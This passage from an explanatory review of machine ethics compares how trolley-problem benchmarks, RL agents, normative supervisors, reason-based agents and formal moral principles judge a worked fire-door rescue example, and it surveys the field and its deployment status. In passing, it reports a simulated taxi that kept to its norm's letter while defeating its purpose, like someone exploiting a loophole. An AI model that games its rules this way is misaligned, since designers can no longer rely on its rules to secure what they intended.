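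In the paper's main example, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can divert it towards three others or push one bystander in front of it. One norm is to avoid harming anyone by direct personal action, and the other is to minimise deaths. The formula gives these scores for the two possible rankings:

| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
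| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scores order the actions correctly under each ranking. But when avoiding personal harm ranks first, two more deaths change the score by only 0.002. A score near 1 shows that an agent obeyed the top norm but gives little information about whether it obeyed the others.

The benchmark's designers compared a random agent with four learning agents. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and learned only from the task reward. Another used PPO with moral costs subtracted from the reward. The remaining two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, maximised reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a limit. These are four of the fourteen reported combinations of problem and ranking:

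| Problem | Top priority | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO with moral costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lever | Fewest human deaths | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Complex lever problem | Fewest human deaths | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Standard push | No personal harm | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice | No personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

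PPO with moral costs had the highest score in all fourteen combinations. Ordinary PPO scored lower than the random agent in twelve, probably because it learned to head for its destination, while the random agent sometimes pulls the lever by accident. The random agent scored 0.955 in the last row without any moral skill, because it seldom pushes anyone onto the track and the norm against pushing has most of the weight.

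PPO with moral costs succeeded, which seems to contradict Nashed and colleagues' view that adjusting rewards is the least effective way to change an agent's behaviour. However, the benchmark came with costs that already reflected the ranking, and experts chose how much weight to give them. The developers in the self-driving car study had to invent their own penalties, and most of them failed at that step.

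The agent incurs the penalty for breaking a norm such as "do not push" only once per run, so pushes after the first add no penalty under that norm. The strict ranking also can't represent dilemmas in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

### Is obeying norms the same as being ethical?

A program can obey any norm, including a pointless or cruel one. The Pac-Man supervisor would work the same way if the norm required eating as many ghosts as possible. Neufeld and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that ethical and legal norms differ in how they arise but not in what follows from them, and that Pac-Man offers few chances to work with meaningful ethical norms.

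Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make the objection more precise. In research on norms for artificial agents, compliance counts as moral behaviour only because someone has stipulated that the norms are moral. They find that reward functions depend on the same kind of stipulation. In an example from Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them, so it asks. If the answer is "kill", killing gets a high reward and is therefore right by the model's own standard.

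The taxi supports the objection in a different way. It never broke its norm, which was reasonable, but it still defeated the norm's purpose. An observer has to know why the norm exists to recognise this, and the rule doesn't contain the reason.

Knoks and Slavkovik recommend methods that can justify a decision by the reasons for and against it. They note that a reason can be outweighed without disappearing. Someone who misses a friend's dinner to save a drowning child does the right thing, but the promise to attend still explains why they should apologise. The same idea explains some contrary-to-duty obligations, because the reason behind the broken duty remains. A single reward number can't represent that reason separately because it merges all the reasons into one total.

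*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a working agent of this type. It delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may meet people or see them fall into the water. Its rules link facts to duties, so a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push them off. A priority order settles conflicts between these duties.

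The agent learns these rules from a "moral judge". If the agent continues its delivery while someone is drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue the person, and the agent adds that rule. Separate components then carry out the duties. One can block moves that would push someone off the bridge, and another learns how to perform a rescue. In the first experiments, the agent learned its reasons from this feedback and acted on them.

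This answers part of the objection, because the agent can identify the fact that made an action obligatory, and people can add a missing reason without rewriting the whole system. But its rules have much the same form as the Pac-Man supervisor's, in that their conclusions hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. In the experiments, the judge was a program that followed rules, so the moral content still came from whoever wrote those rules.

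The thesis argues that the agent's actions are morally justifiable if its reasoning is sound. Its example is an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing, and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz considers this reasoning arguably sound, but many people who object to pushing the man in the footbridge case would disagree. As the judge, they could teach the agent the opposite priority, and it would then have the same kind of justification for leaving the other person to drown.

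## One problem judged by every definition

The bridge agent, the Pac-Man supervisor and the other systems worked on different problems, so it is hard to tell whether different verdicts reflect different ethics. An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, allows a direct comparison.

A fire has trapped a person behind a glass door, and the smoke is too thick for the person to find the way out alone. A robot outside has time for two moves before the fire reaches the room. It can break the door and then lead the person out, or it can wait, in which case the person dies. A broken door has a utility of −1, the person's safety +10 and the person's death −10, so the rescue totals 9 and waiting totals −10.

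### Judging one move at a time

The consequence engine simulates only the robot's next move, so it predicts no benefit to the person from breaking the door. The person would still be inside afterwards, just as if the robot had waited. A longer simulation doesn't help, because the engine still leaves out the robot's second move and so predicts that the person dies either way. When the person's scores are equal, the engine compares only the robot's safety, so the robot waits if broken glass could damage it.

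The engine would choose the rescue if a designer offered "break the door and lead the person out" as a single task. The verdict therefore depends on how the designer divides the rescue into actions.

Juno applies double effect to single acts. It forbids breaking the door because that act has a negative total and the principle requires a positive one. Waiting fails the same condition, so no option is permissible. Juno does nothing, and the person dies. Combining the two moves into one act raises the total to 9, but the principle still forbids it because the broken door is now a bad means to a good end, like the lights in the smart home.

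The normative supervisor filters out moves that break its rules, so the result depends on which rules it has. A norm against damaging property rules out "break the door", so the robot waits. If the designer added an exception for fires with someone inside, the supervisor would allow both moves, and the robot would take the one to which its training gave the higher value.

A norm against letting people die is hard to write because it must specify when waiting counts as letting someone die. If waiting counts only when the fire is about to arrive, the norm has no effect on the robot's first move. By the second move, the door is still intact and there is no time left for a rescue, so the robot is trapped like Pac-Man in the corridor. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a rule that standing outside an unbroken door already counts as letting the person die.

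### Judging the whole rescue

Ethan, which ranks labelled plans, compares "damages property" with "harms a person" and chooses the rescue. This works only if somebody has labelled waiting as harming a person. Without that label, waiting violates nothing, so Ethan ranks it above the rescue.

The planner with ranked values also chooses the rescue if "nobody ever dies" ranks above "nothing is ever broken". If the designer puts both values on the same level, each option satisfies one of them, so neither is better.

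The six principles for plans give different verdicts, and these also depend on where the modeller puts the −1. Since Krarup and colleagues allow an action's utility to disagree with the utilities of its effects, the modeller could attach the −1 to the fact that the door is broken, to the act of breaking it, or to a separate fact, such as a repair bill. The definitions by Lindner and colleagues then give these verdicts on the rescue:

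| Principle | −1 for the broken door | −1 for the act of breaking | −1 for the repair bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
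| Double effect | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |

If the −1 is assigned to the broken door, do-no-harm forbids the rescue because the door would have stayed intact if the robot had done nothing, and double effect forbids it because the damage is a means to the person's safety. If the −1 is assigned to the repair bill instead, the damage no longer counts as a bad means, because the person would get out even if no bill were sent.

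Only the utilitarian verdict is the same in all three columns. The other five verdicts change even though the robot does the same thing to the same door. Do-no-harm never forbids doing nothing, so it also permits waiting in every column.

### Judging a policy

The method used with the self-driving car searches for the best policy that passes a moral test, so its verdict depends on which states the developer has forbidden. If the developer forbids broken doors, the robot must wait. If the developer forbids the person's death, the robot must attempt the rescue. If the developer forbids both, no policy passes. No policy would pass either if death were forbidden and the rescue worked only nine times in ten.

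The duties version replaces the list with penalties and a tolerance. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the door and 10 for the death, without discounting. No policy passes with a tolerance below 1. The rescue passes from 1 upwards, and waiting passes from 10 upwards. But a policy can also choose at random. If the robot waits with probability $p$, its expected penalty is

$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times 10 = 1 + 9p.$$

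With a tolerance of 2, the robot could leave the person to die in one fire out of nine and still count as moral.

The planner by Kolker and colleagues compares policies under several moral theories. It rescues the person if utilitarianism ranks above a ban on damaging property, and waits if utilitarianism ranks below the ban. If the two rank equally, every outcome of either policy is open to attack under one of the theories. Both policies then have a non-acceptability of 1, so the planner chooses the one with the lower cost.

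A small change to the example breaks the tie the wrong way. Suppose firefighters have a 10% chance of arriving in time if the robot waits. Waiting is now open to attack only in the 90% of cases where the person dies, so its score falls to 0.9. The rescue always breaks the door, so its score stays at 1. The planner therefore selects waiting, which saves the door at a 90% risk of death, because a certain breach of the ban counts for more than a probable death when the two have equal rank.

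### Where the disagreements come from

The table compares the eight approaches by what they judge, when they judge it, and whether the verdict on one step can depend on other steps. The last column gives each approach's verdict on the fire door, with the −1 attached to the broken door.

| Approach | What it judges | When | Do other steps matter? | Fire door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | The next move | Before each move | No | No reason to break it |
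| Double effect for acts | One act and its effects | At the moment of choice | No | Forbids breaking it |
| Ethan | Ready-made plans | When the usual plans fail | Only if the labels reflect them | Rescue |
| Principles for plans | A finished plan | Before the first action | Yes, except under the deontological principle | Utilitarian permits the rescue; do-no-harm and double effect forbid it |
| Ranked values | The whole course of a plan | During planning | Yes | Rescue, if life ranks above property |
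| Moral constraints on a policy | A policy | Before the first action | Yes, through dead ends and the shared tolerance | Depends on what is forbidden |
| Several theories at once | A policy and all its outcomes | Before the first action | Yes | Depends on how the theories rank |
| Normative supervisor | The next move | Before each move | No, unless a rule refers to them | Depends on the norms |

Keeping the moral theory the same and changing only what it judges can show which disagreements are about ethics. A utilitarian who compares single moves scores breaking the door −1 and waiting 0, and therefore waits. Adding the predicted death changes the scores to −11 and −10, so the utilitarian still waits. A utilitarian who compares whole plans scores the rescue 9 and waiting −10, and therefore chooses the rescue, although the theory and the utilities are the same.

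A Markov decision process avoids this problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, breaking the door is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

Judging the same whole plan by different theories gives a different kind of disagreement. The utilitarian and do-no-harm principles both cover the broken door and the rescued person, so looking further ahead can't make their verdicts agree. They differ on the moral question of whether a robot may cause a small harm to prevent a much greater one.

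Double effect involves both kinds of disagreement. Under this principle, planning further ahead removes the objection to breaking the door as a single act, but not the objection to using the damage as a means.

Some of the remaining disagreements come from what people have entered into the model. A developer who forbids broken doors but leaves out deaths probably forgot to consider fires, rather than adopting an unusual moral theory. As with the smart home, a test scenario with a fire would reveal the mistake, but a proof that the program follows its own rules would not.

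### How surveys divide the field

Surveys of machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, mostly use other distinctions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classifies 48 machines, described in 49 papers, by ethical theory, technology, and other design choices, such as how their developers evaluated them. It places the consequence engine in the consequentialist group, Ethan in the deontological group, and HERA among the systems that combine theories.

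This shows which theory a system uses, but not whether it applies to a move or to a plan. The survey does separate systems that select actions from those that only provide judgements. By that standard, the original consequence engine selects actions, while the version Dennis and colleagues rebuilt for the model checker provides judgements, though both evaluate the robot's next move.

The survey's technology categories come closest to identifying sequential systems. One of the 48 machines uses Markov models, and two use reinforcement learning. But adding these up doesn't give the number of systems that look beyond the next action. Ethan, for instance, compares plans, but the survey classifies it as rule-based.

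*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) groups systems by technique and intended setting. Nallur notes that model checking allowed Ethan's designers to work with plans instead of individual actions. However, the survey is inaccurate in describing the chosen plan as the one that violates the fewest ethical concerns, because the worst plan in the scenario with failed brakes violated only one.

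In their 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues organise the field by where a system's moral guidance comes from, how the system reaches a decision, and how researchers evaluate it. They say this taxonomy reflects "the sequential nature of decision-making", by which they mean the sequence from guidance to decision to evaluation, not a series of actions by the machine.

The survey lists a 2024 paper by Limarga and colleagues under act utilitarianism together with HERA. HERA scores single acts, while the 2024 paper assigns a value to a whole plan and offers several ways to combine utilities into that value. The two systems could give opposite verdicts on the fire door. If HERA's utilitarian principle were applied to each move separately, it would rule out breaking the door, while a program that added up the utilities of the whole plan would choose the rescue.

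In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) cover work published before January 2024. Their search returned 605 results. They give the number of papers left after selection as 62 in the introduction and 48 in the description of their method. They classify these papers by type of learning, ethical theory, and the part of the learning system that researchers changed to make the agent behave ethically.

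In their tables, 22 papers change the reward function and eight change the policy function. Thirteen use several objectives at once, such as profit and ethical behaviour, and only three use constrained or safe reinforcement learning. These counts support Nashed and colleagues' view that adjusting rewards is the most popular method.

Not every paper in this review concerns sequential decisions, even though reinforcement learning is built on Markov decision processes. The review includes *bandit* problems, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. In one example, the program recommends films and withholds some of them from underage users. The "public civility game" is sequential, because an agent whose path is blocked by rubbish has to learn to make a detour to a bin, and the first steps of the detour make sense only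 because of the later ones. The alternative is to throw the rubbish at other agents.

None of these surveys has a category for systems that look beyond the next action, so none provides a count of them. Krah and Tröschel (2026) have since published an updated survey of implementations in *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*.

Vishwanath and colleagues also found it hard to see many of the examples as specifically ethical. A grid with forbidden squares, for instance, could equally illustrate safe learning or following a user's preferences. This raises the question of what makes a decision ethical, whether it involves one step or many.

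### McDermott's objection

The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a strict definition in *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI* (2008). He distinguished ethical reasoning, which works out what morality requires, from ethical decision making, which in his view occurs only when self-interest conflicts with duty. Someone who finds a wallet full of cash and considers keeping it faces such a conflict, while someone working out the correct answer to a stranger's dilemma is only reasoning about ethics.

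By this standard, nothing the robot does at the fire door is an ethical decision, because it has nothing to gain by leaving the person inside. A risk of damage to the robot wouldn't change that. The consequence engine already scores such damage, but a programmer chose the score and could change it at any time, and nothing suggests that the robot minds being damaged.

One could reply that whatever these systems are built to maximise functions as an equivalent of self-interest. The simulated taxi that waited until it was allowed to speed behaved much like a person looking for a loophole. But points are probably not good for the taxi in the way that money is good for the person with the wallet.

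One can also reject McDermott's definition as too narrow. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients faces an ethical decision even with no personal stake in it. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* gives a more modest example, treating whether a robot vacuum cleaner spares a ladybird in its path as already a moral matter. The choice matters for the ladybird even though the robot has no stake in whether it dies.

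One could also accept that these machines aren't moral agents and use "ethical" only for the content of their decisions. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly avoid the term "moral agent" for the systems they survey and call them "ethical machines". They base this on the philosopher Kenneth Himma's view that moral agents need consciousness and intentionality, which current systems do not seem to have.

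This seems the best way to understand the term in work on planning and verification. Researchers want to know whether the robot breaks the door, and they can answer that without settling whether it was tempted to wait. McDermott's distinction also doesn't depend on whether the decision concerns a single act or a sequence. A single act, such as keeping the wallet, can involve temptation, and a rescue plan with a hundred steps may involve none.

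### Are any of these systems in real use?

In 2023, Nashed and colleagues described ethical decision-making systems as "still largely imagined" and said they knew of none operating in the real world. They contrasted them with predictive systems designed to be fair, which public bodies and others were already using.

The evidence since then is indirect but suggests the same conclusion. Winfield said in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use. That December, Zhong and colleagues wrote that existing planning tools offered little support for ethical awareness. The rescue agents of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues and the trolley problems in *MoralityGym*, both from 2026, exist only in simulation.

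None of these researchers searched systematically for systems in use, so a company could be running one without their knowledge. Nashed and colleagues point out that decision-making software is often part of a larger system, which makes it hard for regulators and the public to find out where it operates. To audit a driverless car, for example, an outsider would need the car and all its software.

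The answer also depends on what counts as such a system. Sequential decision making is widely used, and a driverless car that brakes for pedestrians has safety built into its design, which makes it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. Companies also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this is different from checking a plan or policy against a formal moral principle. Systems that do this kind of checking appear to remain in the laboratory.

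This limits what researchers can know about them. Nashed and colleagues knew of no rigorous research on whom deployed sequential systems harm. They also say that flaws in a decision-making model are nearly impossible to find until the agent acts in the real world, because a policy can be optimal for the model and still wrong for the situation. But deploying a system to find its flaws is expensive and often unsafe. A developer who forgot to list deaths among the forbidden states might not discover the mistake until the system was used in a real fire.
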